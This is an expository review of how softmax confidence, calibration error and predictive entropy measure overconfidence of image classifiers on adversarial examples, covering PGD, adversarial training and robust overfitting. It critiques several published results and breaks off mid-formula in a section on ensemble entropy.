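# Logit variance, softmax confidence and entropy as measures of overconfidence on adversarial examples

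## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the meanings of overconfidence

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It also gives a probability for that class, which people read as a sign of how sure the program is. This probability can be badly misleading on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier err. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* that such alterations tend to produce very confident mistakes.

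Researchers measure how sure a classifier is by its largest predicted probability (softmax confidence), the entropy of its predicted probabilities, or the variance of the raw scores from which those probabilities are computed (logit variance). These measures describe the classifier's output, but they don't by themselves show that it is overconfident. The literature uses "overconfident" in at least three different senses.

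### From an image to a probability

Much of the research on adversarial examples uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and frog. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. It returns ten raw scores, called logits, one for each class. A logit can be any real number and is meaningful mainly in comparison with the other nine.

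The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$, the probability of that class is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and its probability is the softmax confidence, or "confidence" for short.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and frog, and a picture of a cat produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts "cat" with confidence 0.67. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when each is divided by the sum. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.87, and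 halving them to 1, 0.5 and 0 lowers it to 0.51, but the prediction is still "cat" in both cases.

This second kind of change is a change in temperature, a positive number $T$ that divides all the logits before the softmax. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the two extremes. As $T$ grows without bound, every class approaches the same probability, and as $T$ approaches zero, the confidence approaches one. Dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the logits, so the temperature changes the classifier's confidence but not the class it picks.

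Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the true class. For the cat above it is −ln 0.67, or about 0.4. The loss reaches zero only when that probability is one, so training keeps raising confidence even on images that the classifier already gets right. Guo and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why large modern networks are overconfident on new images.

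### Finding an adversarial example

Suppose someone alters the cat picture a little and the logits become 1, 2 and 0. The classifier now predicts "dog" with confidence 0.67, the same confidence it gave the correct answer, "cat", before the change. The loss rises from 0.41 to 1.41.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define adversarial examples formally. Given an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly, an adversarial example is a valid image $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier assigns to a different class. The most common distance measure for CIFAR-10 is the largest change to any single colour value, and the standard limit is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each of the image's 3,072 values may go up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range, and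 all of them may change at once.

Work on adversarial training uses the term "adversarial example" more loosely, for any image an attack returns, including those the classifier still labels correctly. Only in this sense can a classifier be right on some of its adversarial examples. The share it gets right, measured on test images under a stated attack, is its robust accuracy.

The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs full access to the classifier, and it runs as follows.

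1. Begin at the original image plus a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, that is, how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value.
3. Move every colour value by one fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Bring any value that has strayed too far from the original back to the edge of the limit, and any value outside the valid range back inside it.
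5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\alpha$ for the step size, $L$ for the loss, $\theta$ for the classifier's weights, $y$ for the true class and $\Pi$ for the correction in step 4,

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\right).$$

For example, a colour value of 100 in the original image may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103, steps of 2 levels move it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the attack clips to 108. The value stays there unless the gradient changes sign. A common setting on CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255. These cover 20 levels, so the attack can cross the 16-level range from one edge to the other with two steps left for corrections.

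To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein later showed that PGD can fail because of its fixed step size or the cross-entropy loss. The second cause is directly related to confidence. If the logits are very large, the probability of the true class is so close to one that the gradient rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. In one published CIFAR-10 model, they found that the gradient was zero for almost every colour value. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes the temperature but not the predictions, made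 the same attack far more effective, so the model's large logits had made it look more robust than it was.

Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into a fixed set called AutoAttack: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one of which uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits; FAB, which is also gradient-based; and Square Attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs. When run on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the models' papers had reported in all but two cases. It has since become the usual way to measure robust accuracy.

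### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

The most successful defence is to put the attack inside the training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small after an attacker has done its worst to every image:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

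Here $n$ is the number of training images, $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th image, and the condition under "max" limits how much any single colour value can change. Mądry and colleagues, who made this min-max form standard, read it as two nested problems, with an inner maximisation that attacks the current classifier and an outer minimisation that trains it. In practice the two alternate. For each batch, the training procedure runs a few rounds of PGD on every image, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Each update changes the classifier, so the procedure has to make new adversarial examples for every batch.

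Adversarial training makes networks much more robust, but they still misclassify many adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues trained two wide networks on CIFAR-10. The one trained in the ordinary way classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. The adversarially trained one classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD at the 8/255 limit. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

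Part of the difficulty comes from when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the robust loss on the training images kept improving. They named this robust overfitting.

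This overfitting is unusual because it affected only robustness. Large networks under ordinary training usually do no worse on new images when trained longer, and even here accuracy on unaltered test images rose slightly, from 86.1% at peak robustness to 86.6% at the end of training. Rice and colleagues found the same loss of robustness on photographs of house numbers, on CIFAR-100 and on the much larger ImageNet, where robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Neither gentler learning-rate schedules nor larger networks prevented it. Stopping early was the most effective remedy. With 1,000 training images set aside to choose the stopping point, they came within 0.2 percentage points of the best robust accuracy that a smaller network reached at any time in its training. Some such held-out set is necessary because the problem does not show up on the training images.

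For this reason, papers in the area usually report two versions of each classifier. The best model is the checkpoint, or saved copy, with the highest robust accuracy on the test images, and the last model is the one from the final epoch. The difference between their robust accuracies measures robust overfitting. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) reports typical figures for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Under 20 rounds of PGD, the best model has a robust accuracy of 49.2% and the last model 41.5%. Under AutoAttack, the figures are 45.7% and 39.7%.

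Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two is that the last model has become overconfident on the adversarial examples it trains on, and that this makes it perform worse on new ones. To evaluate this, we need to know what they mean by "overconfident".

### Three things called overconfidence

One usage concerns errors alone. A model is overconfident if it is very sure of itself when it is wrong. Write $\hat{p}$ for the confidence, $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class and $y$ for the true one. The measure is then the average confidence on wrong predictions,

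$$o = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{p} \mid \hat{y} \neq y\right],$$

and it has a companion for underconfidence, the average shortfall from full confidence on right predictions, $u = \mathbb{E}[1 - \hat{p} \mid \hat{y} = y]$. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, take both from earlier work by Mund and colleagues. Grabinski and colleagues use them to compare adversarially trained models with standard models, meaning models trained without adversarial examples, and find the former less confident in their errors.

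Average confidence on misclassified images is an appealing measure because users have most reason to fear confident errors. However, it ignores how often errors occur, and Wenger and colleagues describe it as independent of accuracy. A model that misclassifies one image in a thousand gets the same score as one that misclassifies every second image if their errors have the same confidence. The score also cannot reach zero. On CIFAR-10 it is always at least 0.1, because the largest of ten class probabilities cannot be smaller than that.

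In the more common usage, a classifier is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy. It is calibrated if its confidence matches the rate at which it is right. In Guo and colleagues' example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. If only 70 are, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are, it is underconfident. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) defines both terms for binary classifiers by the sign of confidence minus accuracy at a given confidence level.

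To get a single number for a whole set of predictions, one sorts them into bins by confidence and compares the two quantities in each. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, with $B_m$ for the predictions in bin $m$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|,$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf is their average confidence. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images they measured an ECE of 4.9% for LeNet, a small network of an older design, and 16.5% for a modern network of 110 layers, whose average confidence was well above its accuracy.

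The absolute value in the formula removes the direction of the error, so a large ECE may come from too little confidence as well as from too much. It also prevents errors in different bins from cancelling. If a model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.95 and another 100 at 0.75, with 85 correct in each group, its average confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.85. But it is overconfident by 0.10 in the first group and underconfident by 0.10 in the second, so its ECE is 0.10.

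ECE is also not a very good estimate. According to *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the binned version is biased and tends to overstate the true error. This is partly because accuracy in a bin with few predictions will differ from confidence by chance, and the absolute value counts every such difference as an error. The estimate also depends on the number of bins. Berta and colleagues propose a method without bins, and they split the average absolute error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which shows the direction that ECE leaves out. Grabinski and colleagues consider ECE hard to interpret for models with an accuracy below 50%, because a model that is nearly always wrong, and less confident in its few right answers than in its many wrong ones, can still have a comparatively low ECE. Accuracy below 50% is normal under attack, and both models of Zhang and colleagues'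 18-layer network fall below that level.

A short calculation links confident errors to calibration. Multiply $o$ by the share of wrong predictions, and subtract $u$ times the share of right ones. The terms rearrange into something simpler:

$$o \cdot P(\hat{y} \neq y) - u \cdot P(\hat{y} = y) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] - P(\hat{y} = y).$$

The right-hand side is average confidence minus accuracy. Wenger and colleagues proved that the absolute value of the left-hand side cannot exceed the calibration error. An average confidence far from the accuracy therefore guarantees miscalibration, but miscalibration does not guarantee such a gap, as the two groups of 100 predictions show. The equation also shows that a high $o$, the average confidence on errors, is compatible with perfect calibration if errors are rare enough. The two usages agree only on a set made up entirely of errors, where accuracy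 is zero and all confidence is excess. Keeping only the attacks that succeeded, as Croce and Hein's strict definition of an adversarial example does, produces such a set.

Zhang and colleagues use "overconfidence" in another sense, to describe predictions that concentrate on one class. Their heatmaps of predicted labels for the adversarial examples made during training show that the last model's predictions concentrate on the true class, while the best model's are more spread out. They measure overconfidence as the logit variance averaged over adversarial examples. This measure does not depend on whether the predictions are right.

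This usage differs considerably from the other two. The last model's predictions fall on the true class, so the pattern partly reflects high robust accuracy on the training images, and that accuracy may justify the high confidence. The observation could still matter for robustness, since a model may well learn little from adversarial examples it already classifies correctly with high confidence. But that would be a claim about how concentrated the predictions are, and it could hold even if the model's confidence did not exceed its accuracy.

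### A worked case

To illustrate the difference, suppose a ten-class model gives every image a probability of 0.90 for one class and splits the remaining 0.10 equally among the other nine. Under attack, it correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 training images and 450 of 1,000 test images. The test accuracy is realistic, as the accuracies above show.

| | Training adversarial examples | Test adversarial examples |
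|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Average confidence on wrong predictions | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0 | 0.45 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.45 |

The model is perfectly calibrated on the training examples but overconfident by 0.45 on the test examples, which is a very large gap. The average confidence on wrong predictions is 0.90 in both columns, so it does not distinguish the two sets. In Zhang and colleagues' sense, the model is overconfident on the training examples, even though nine in ten of its predictions there are correct and its confidence matches its accuracy.

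The two columns differ only because of the labels, so a more sophisticated measure of the outputs would not help. Apart from which class ranks first, the ten probabilities are the same for all 2,000 images, and so is anything computed from them without knowing the true class. This includes the entropy and the logit variance, since the probabilities determine the logits up to a shared additive constant, which does not affect their variance.

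No single temperature can calibrate the model on both the training and test examples either, because its confidence is the same on both sets but its accuracy differs. Dividing all logits by about 2.2 would lower the confidence from 0.90 to 0.45 on every image. The model would then be calibrated on the test examples but *under*confident by 0.45 on the training examples. Its predictions would stay the same on all 2,000 images.

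A measure computed from a model's outputs alone shows how concentrated a prediction is. It is evidence of overconfidence only when compared with accuracy on the same images under the same attack, because the attack determines how the images are altered and so affects both confidence and accuracy. If the last model is more confident than the best model on training adversarial examples, it may also classify more of them correctly, in which case the extra confidence does not indicate a fault.

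## Softmax confidence

Softmax confidence, $\max_k p_k$, is often called the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. With $K$ classes it lies between $1/K$ and 1. It requires no extra computation beyond the prediction, and on unaltered images it is good at identifying wrong predictions. Kalita and Singh (2026) note in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that more elaborate scores have rarely outperformed it at that task.

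### What a single probability leaves out

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential gives the confidence in terms of the logits. With $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class,

$$\max_k p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \hat{y}} e^{-(z_{\hat{y}} - z_j)}}.$$

Softmax confidence depends on the top logit's leads over the other logits only through one sum, so very different leads can give the same confidence. Suppose a ten-class model has confidence 0.60. If one rival class has all of the remaining 0.40, the top logit leads that rival by only ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. If the nine other classes share the 0.40 equally, at 0.044 each, the top logit leads each of them by 2.60. An attacker has a much smaller gap to close in the first case.

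Confidence also flattens out near its upper limit. If the top logit leads nine equal rivals by 10, the confidence is 0.9996. Doubling the lead to 20 adds only 0.0004, so the logits can keep growing while the confidence hardly changes.

Softmax confidence is the probability of whichever class the model ranks highest. During a successful attack, that class changes from the right one to a wrong one, so the measured confidence depends heavily on where the attack stops.

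### How the attack determines the reading

The cat picture from the previous section has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog. Suppose that each step of an attack on a standard model lowers the cat logit by 0.5 and raises the dog logit by 0.5, while the same step on an adversarially trained model moves each by only 0.05.

| Model and stage of the attack | Logits (cat, dog, frog) | Prediction | Confidence |
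|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, before the attack | 2, 1, 0 | cat | 0.67 |
| Standard, after one step | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | tie | 0.45 |
| Standard, after two steps | 1, 2, 0 | dog | 0.67 |
| Standard, after six steps | −1, 4, 0 | dog | 0.98 |
| Adversarially trained, after six steps | 1.7, 1.3, 0 | cat | 0.54 |

On the standard model, softmax confidence falls until the label is about to flip, then climbs above its starting value. If the attacker stops just past the decision boundary, where two classes tie, the model makes the error with low confidence, but that confidence becomes very high if the attacker continues. On the adversarially trained model, the six steps do not change the label and only lower the confidence in the right answer.

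PGD keeps going because of its loss. The cross-entropy loss responds to the logits as follows, with $y$ for the true class:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq y).$$

The attack raises the loss by pushing the true class's logit down and every other logit up in proportion to its probability. This push continues after the predicted label changes. As $p_y$ shrinks, the loss's derivative with respect to the true class's logit approaches −1, its largest magnitude, and most of the upward push goes to the wrong class that already has the highest probability.

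*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) distinguishes PGD and its one-step predecessor, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from minimum-norm attacks. PGD and FGSM use the whole permitted change to make the true class as improbable as they can. Minimum-norm attacks, which include the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) and FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, look for the smallest change that causes an error. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) describes FAB as moving along the decision boundary towards the point nearest the original image. At the boundary, the two leading classes have equal probabilities.

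An attacker can also choose the confidence directly. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) changes the stopping rule so that the search succeeds only when the model gives the wrong class a set minimum confidence. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) instead raised the logits of two wrong classes together. Confidence stayed near 0.6 because the two classes split the probability, even as the altered images became steadily better at fooling a second network, so confidence understated the strength of these examples. The experiment put no limit on the size of the change, so it shows what is possible rather than what happens at 8/255. *LiST* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks on a model's uncertainty, rather than its label, ruined its calibration and left its accuracy intact.

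*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the average confidence of an 18-layer baseline network separately for right and wrong predictions. On wrong predictions, it rose from 0.50 for unaltered images to 0.55 under C&W, 0.58 under FGSM, 0.62 under 20 steps of PGD and 0.64 under 100 steps. On right predictions, it stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. Part of the rise may come from stronger attacks causing errors on additional images. Even so, the average confidence of a model's errors is hard to interpret without the name of the attack and the number of steps.

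### Standard models under attack

Kalita and Singh measured how badly softmax confidence can fail to detect adversarial examples. They took 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks, none of them adversarially trained, and ran ten steps of PGD on 500 test images at a time. They then tested whether confidence could separate the attacked images from unaltered ones, assuming that the networks would be less confident on the attacked images.

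They measure how well confidence separates unaltered images from attacked ones by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). An ROC curve plots the share of unaltered images that a confidence threshold accepts against the share of attacked images that it wrongly accepts, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unaltered image has higher confidence than a randomly chosen attacked one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC of confidence was 0.370 when the attack could change each colour value by at most 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255.

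These values are far below the 0.5 expected by chance. At 8/255, the attacked image had the higher confidence in about 98% of pairs, so anyone who trusted the more confident prediction would nearly always have trusted the wrong one. On unaltered images, the same networks' confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.920. A defender could reverse the rule and treat extreme confidence as suspicious, but this would work only against attackers who keep altering the image after the label changes, and it would also flag the many ordinary images that a network classifies with near certainty.

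The result changed when Kalita and Singh changed the attack's objective on four of the same networks. They added a term that favored wrong predictions that persisted under mild changes to the image, such as a slight blur or a two-degree rotation. Under plain PGD at 4/255, confidence separated right from wrong predictions on the attacked images with an AUROC of 0.10, meaning that wrong predictions usually had higher confidence than right ones. With a heavy weight on the new term, the AUROC rose to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The attack also became much weaker, changing 6% of predictions instead of 98%.

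They included these mild changes because their paper tests an alternative to confidence, a score that measures how stable a prediction is when the image changes slightly. The score separated images attacked with plain PGD from unaltered images with an AUROC of 0.83 at 2/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. The AUROC fell to 0.05 at 8/255 against the attacker who optimised for stability. A detector that works where confidence fails can therefore fail in the same way once an attacker targets it.

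Standard models also show a link between vulnerability to attack and poor calibration on unaltered images. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, used the C&W attack to find the smallest change that would flip each test image's predicted label. They sorted the images by the size of that change into ten equal groups, then compared the model's average confidence with its accuracy on the unaltered images in each group.

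Both confidence and accuracy were lower for the easily attacked images, but confidence still exceeded accuracy in every group on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The expected calibration error (ECE) was generally largest among the easily attacked images and close to zero among the hardest to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, since the most easily attacked tenth of its images was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

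This is roughly what one would expect from overconfident networks. If a tiny change to an image can flip the prediction, the image lies close to a decision boundary, where a model ought to be unsure. Qin and colleagues used the finding to adjust the training labels. They set the target probability of the true class below one for the groups of training images that were easier to attack, and after each epoch they corrected each group's target by the difference between confidence and accuracy on matching held-out images. This improved calibration. They could not have sorted the training images by confidence instead, because a network that has fitted its training set is almost 100% confident on nearly all of it. This limitation matters for any study of confidence during training.

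### Adversarially trained models compared with standard ones

Grabinski and colleagues made the largest early comparison of adversarially trained and standard models. They collected 71 adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. They trained a standard counterpart for each CIFAR architecture and used existing ones for ImageNet. The standard models had no extra training data, even where their adversarially trained counterparts did, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of adversarial training.

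The researchers recorded confidence on unaltered images, under PGD, and under Square Attack, which they call Squares and which makes random changes within the perturbation limit until the predicted label changes. Most of the robust models had been trained on PGD or a similar attack, but none had been trained on Squares.

On CIFAR-10, the standard models were highly confident in all their predictions, including the wrong ones. Under PGD, they were on average more confident when wrong than when right. The robust models were less confident overall, their confidence separated right from wrong predictions more clearly, and their average confidence barely changed under Squares. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Grabinski and colleagues measure overconfidence as average confidence on wrong predictions, and by this measure the robust models were consistently less overconfident.

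Confidence depended on architecture as well as training. Four models had unusually low confidence in both right and wrong answers. They were robust and standard versions of two designs. One design normalises the network's internal features and final weights, which limits how large the logits can become, and the other averages three networks. These models were not well calibrated, because their confidence in correct answers was too low.

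Grabinski and colleagues then tested whether confidence could identify errors, and reported AUROC values for two architectures on CIFAR-10. Here the AUROC is the probability that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one under the same conditions.

| Network | Unaltered | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer, standard | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 18-layer, adversarially trained | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
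| Wide 28-layer, standard | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Wide 28-layer, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Adversarial training made confidence a slightly less reliable sign of correctness on unaltered images but a far more reliable one under PGD. The standard networks' PGD scores of 0.09 and 0.28 are below chance, much like those in Kalita and Singh's experiment. Under Squares, the standard networks did well and the robust ones did somewhat better. The paper is inconsistent about this last advantage. According to its results section, the robust models are better at recognising errors under Squares, but according to its discussion, the two groups are equally able.

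A second test compared confidence on correctly classified unaltered images with confidence on misclassified attacked ones, to see whether it could reveal an attack. The standard models' confidence failed completely to reveal PGD attacks, but it was almost as good as the robust models' at revealing Squares attacks. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models overfit to the kind of attack used in training, and that they are less overconfident but not better calibrated in general.

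The attacks' stopping rules could also explain this result. PGD goes on raising the loss after the label flips, but Squares, as they describe it, stops at the flip. Squares should therefore produce low-confidence errors on any model, so confidence would reveal those errors with or without adversarial training. If so, the standard models look good under Squares because the attack stops before raising their confidence in the wrong label. Telling the two explanations apart would require an attack that was not used to train the robust models and that keeps raising the loss after the label flips.

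The Squares attack may have been too weak on the CIFAR datasets to test the models properly. The standard models matched or exceeded the robust ones in accuracy there, which is unexpected because the standard models had no defense against attacks. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the standard model's accuracy fell to 11.5%, while the robust models kept between 42% and 61%.

### A calibration error that is too large

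Grabinski and colleagues also report the average ECE for each group on CIFAR-10. On unaltered images it is 0.67 for the standard models and 0.19 for the robust ones. It is 0.68 and 0.27 under PGD, and 0.66 and 0.21 under Squares. If these figures are taken at face value, adversarial training removes most of the calibration error.

The first figure cannot be an ordinary ECE. In any bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence is at most the distance of the one from 1 plus the distance of the other from 1. Summing over the bins with their weights gives

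$$\mathrm{ECE} \le (1 - \text{accuracy}) + (1 - \text{average confidence}).$$

A standard CIFAR-10 model with 95% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.97 therefore has an ECE of at most 0.08. An ECE of 0.67 at that accuracy would require an average confidence of 0.38 or lower, but the same paper describes the standard models as highly confident. Even the less accurate counterparts, at around 88%, would need an average confidence below 0.45.

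Other measurements are far smaller. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) lists nine ECE values, from 0.8% to 4.3%, for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 under different calibration methods. Kalita and Singh found values between 0.8% and 1.8% for seven networks that they adapted to CIFAR-10.

The definition in Grabinski and colleagues' paper may explain the discrepancy. It includes an exponent, written $r$ here:

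$$\mathrm{ECE}_r = \left( \mathbb{E}\left[\, \left| \hat{p} - P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p}) \right|^r \,\right] \right)^{1/r}.$$

Ordinary ECE has $r = 1$. The paper allows any value up to infinity, and neither its main text nor its appendix states which one the table uses. Because no gap can exceed 1, a model with an ordinary ECE of at most 0.08 has an $\mathrm{ECE}_r$ of at most $0.08^{1/r}$. This bound is 0.28 for $r = 2$ and reaches 0.67 only when $r$ is above 6. As $r$ grows, the measure approaches the largest gap in any single bin, which a few badly judged images can determine. The 0.67 could therefore come from a large exponent or from a mistake in the calculation. In either case, the table does not show that standard models' confidence is off by 67 percentage points on ordinary photographs, or that adversarial training reduces the average error by 48 points.

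The CIFAR-100 results give less support to the claim that robust models are better calibrated. Under PGD, the average ECE was 0.22 for the standard models and 0.23 for the robust ones, although the table's caption says that the robust models had lower values throughout. Grabinski and colleagues' warning about ECE at accuracies below 50% applies here, and they add that when a model is nearly always wrong, ECE reduces to its average confidence on errors. Their finding about confidence on wrong predictions does not depend on the ECE table and is sounder than the calibration claim.

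### Newer measurements

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025), a larger study of ImageNet models, found instead that calibration error tended to increase with adversarial training. The study evaluated 326 published models on nine qualities and compared adversarially trained models with matching standard ones. It measured calibration error on unaltered images, as the geometric mean of ECE and a variant that adapts its bins to the data. The paper calls the increase a trend and leaves it out of its summary of what adversarial training changes, so this result is weaker evidence than the findings on accuracy and robustness.

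This need not contradict the finding that robust models are less overconfident, since ECE also counts underconfidence, and a model can become less confident in its mistakes by becoming less confident in all its predictions. The 18-layer network in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* seems to be an example. Its average confidence on unaltered images was 0.84 when right and 0.50 when wrong. The paper elsewhere reports 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for its adversarially trained 18-layer baseline. If these figures describe the same network, its overall average confidence was about 0.79, which makes it underconfident by 0.06.

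Under 100 steps of PGD, the gap between average confidence and accuracy changes sign. The same calculation, using the paper's reported accuracy of 47.5% for this attack, gives an average confidence of 0.72, which is 0.24 above accuracy. The paper reports an ECE of 0.20 for this case, but ECE can't be smaller than this gap, so at least one of the numbers must come from a different model or run. The direction of the change is believable, but its exact size is uncertain.

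Users often need to know whether a model can decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared six existing adversarial training methods on this ability, using the same architectures, data and attacks for each. They ranked predictions by an uncertainty score, which in their own method is predictive entropy rather than confidence. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all images that the model both answers and gets wrong, averaged over every possible rate of answering, so lower is better.

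They conclude that higher robust accuracy does not reliably bring a better ranking of errors. One comparison under AutoAttack illustrates this. Ordinary adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 51.6% and an AUGRC of 12.3%. TRADES, a method that also trains the model to give similar outputs before and after an attack, was more accurate at 52.9% but had a worse AUGRC of 12.8%. AUGRC mixes accuracy with ranking, but one can separate them. With $a$ for accuracy,

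$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 + a(1-a)(1 - \mathrm{AUROC}).$$

Solving for the AUROC gives about 0.98 for ordinary adversarial training and 0.93 for TRADES, so TRADES did rank its errors less well. But both values are high, and they do not fit Sournac and colleagues' broader claim that uncertainty under attack no longer separates right from wrong predictions.

Sournac and colleagues also measured how many attacked images a model could answer if at most 5% of its answers could be wrong. The best of the three existing methods in that test could answer 26%. Its robust accuracy was about 52%, so it could have answered 55% if it had ranked every correct prediction above every error. It lost more than half of those possible answers because some errors ranked among its most confident predictions, and a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes many correct answers.

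## Predictive entropy

Softmax confidence uses only the largest of the predicted probabilities. Predictive entropy uses all of them. For $K$ classes it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k,$$

where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln K$ when every class has the same probability. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, it lies between 0 and 2.30.

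To see what entropy adds to confidence, write $c$ for the confidence and $q$ for the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to add up to one. Then

$$H(p) = -c\ln c - (1-c)\ln(1-c) + (1-c)\,H(q).$$

The first two terms depend only on confidence. The third depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. It is zero if one of them has all of it and largest if they all have equal shares. The previous section described two ten-class predictions with confidence 0.60. Entropy is 0.67 for the one where a single other class has the remaining probability and 1.55 for the one where it is divided equally among nine.

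Of the two predictions, the one with lower entropy is easier to overturn because its top logit has a much smaller lead. Low entropy therefore does not mean that a prediction is hard to attack.

Predictive entropy adds very little information to softmax confidence when confidence is high. A ten-class prediction with confidence 0.99 must have an entropy between 0.056 and 0.078 nats. With only two classes, entropy adds no information, because the second class must have all the remaining probability and so the confidence determines the entropy.

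Entropy, like confidence, depends on where an attack stops. The cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0 has an entropy of 0.83. The previous section's attack on the standard model raises this to 0.95 when the cat and dog logits are equal, then lowers it to 0.13 after six steps.

### Averaging several predictions

The setup so far is one prediction per image from one network. Many studies of uncertainty instead average several predictions. Some train an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights. Others run one network many times with dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units on each pass. Others use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, and average the predictions from weights sampled from that distribution.

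The entropy of the average splits into two parts. For $T$ predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(T)}$ with average $\bar{p}$,

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p^{(t)}) + I.$$

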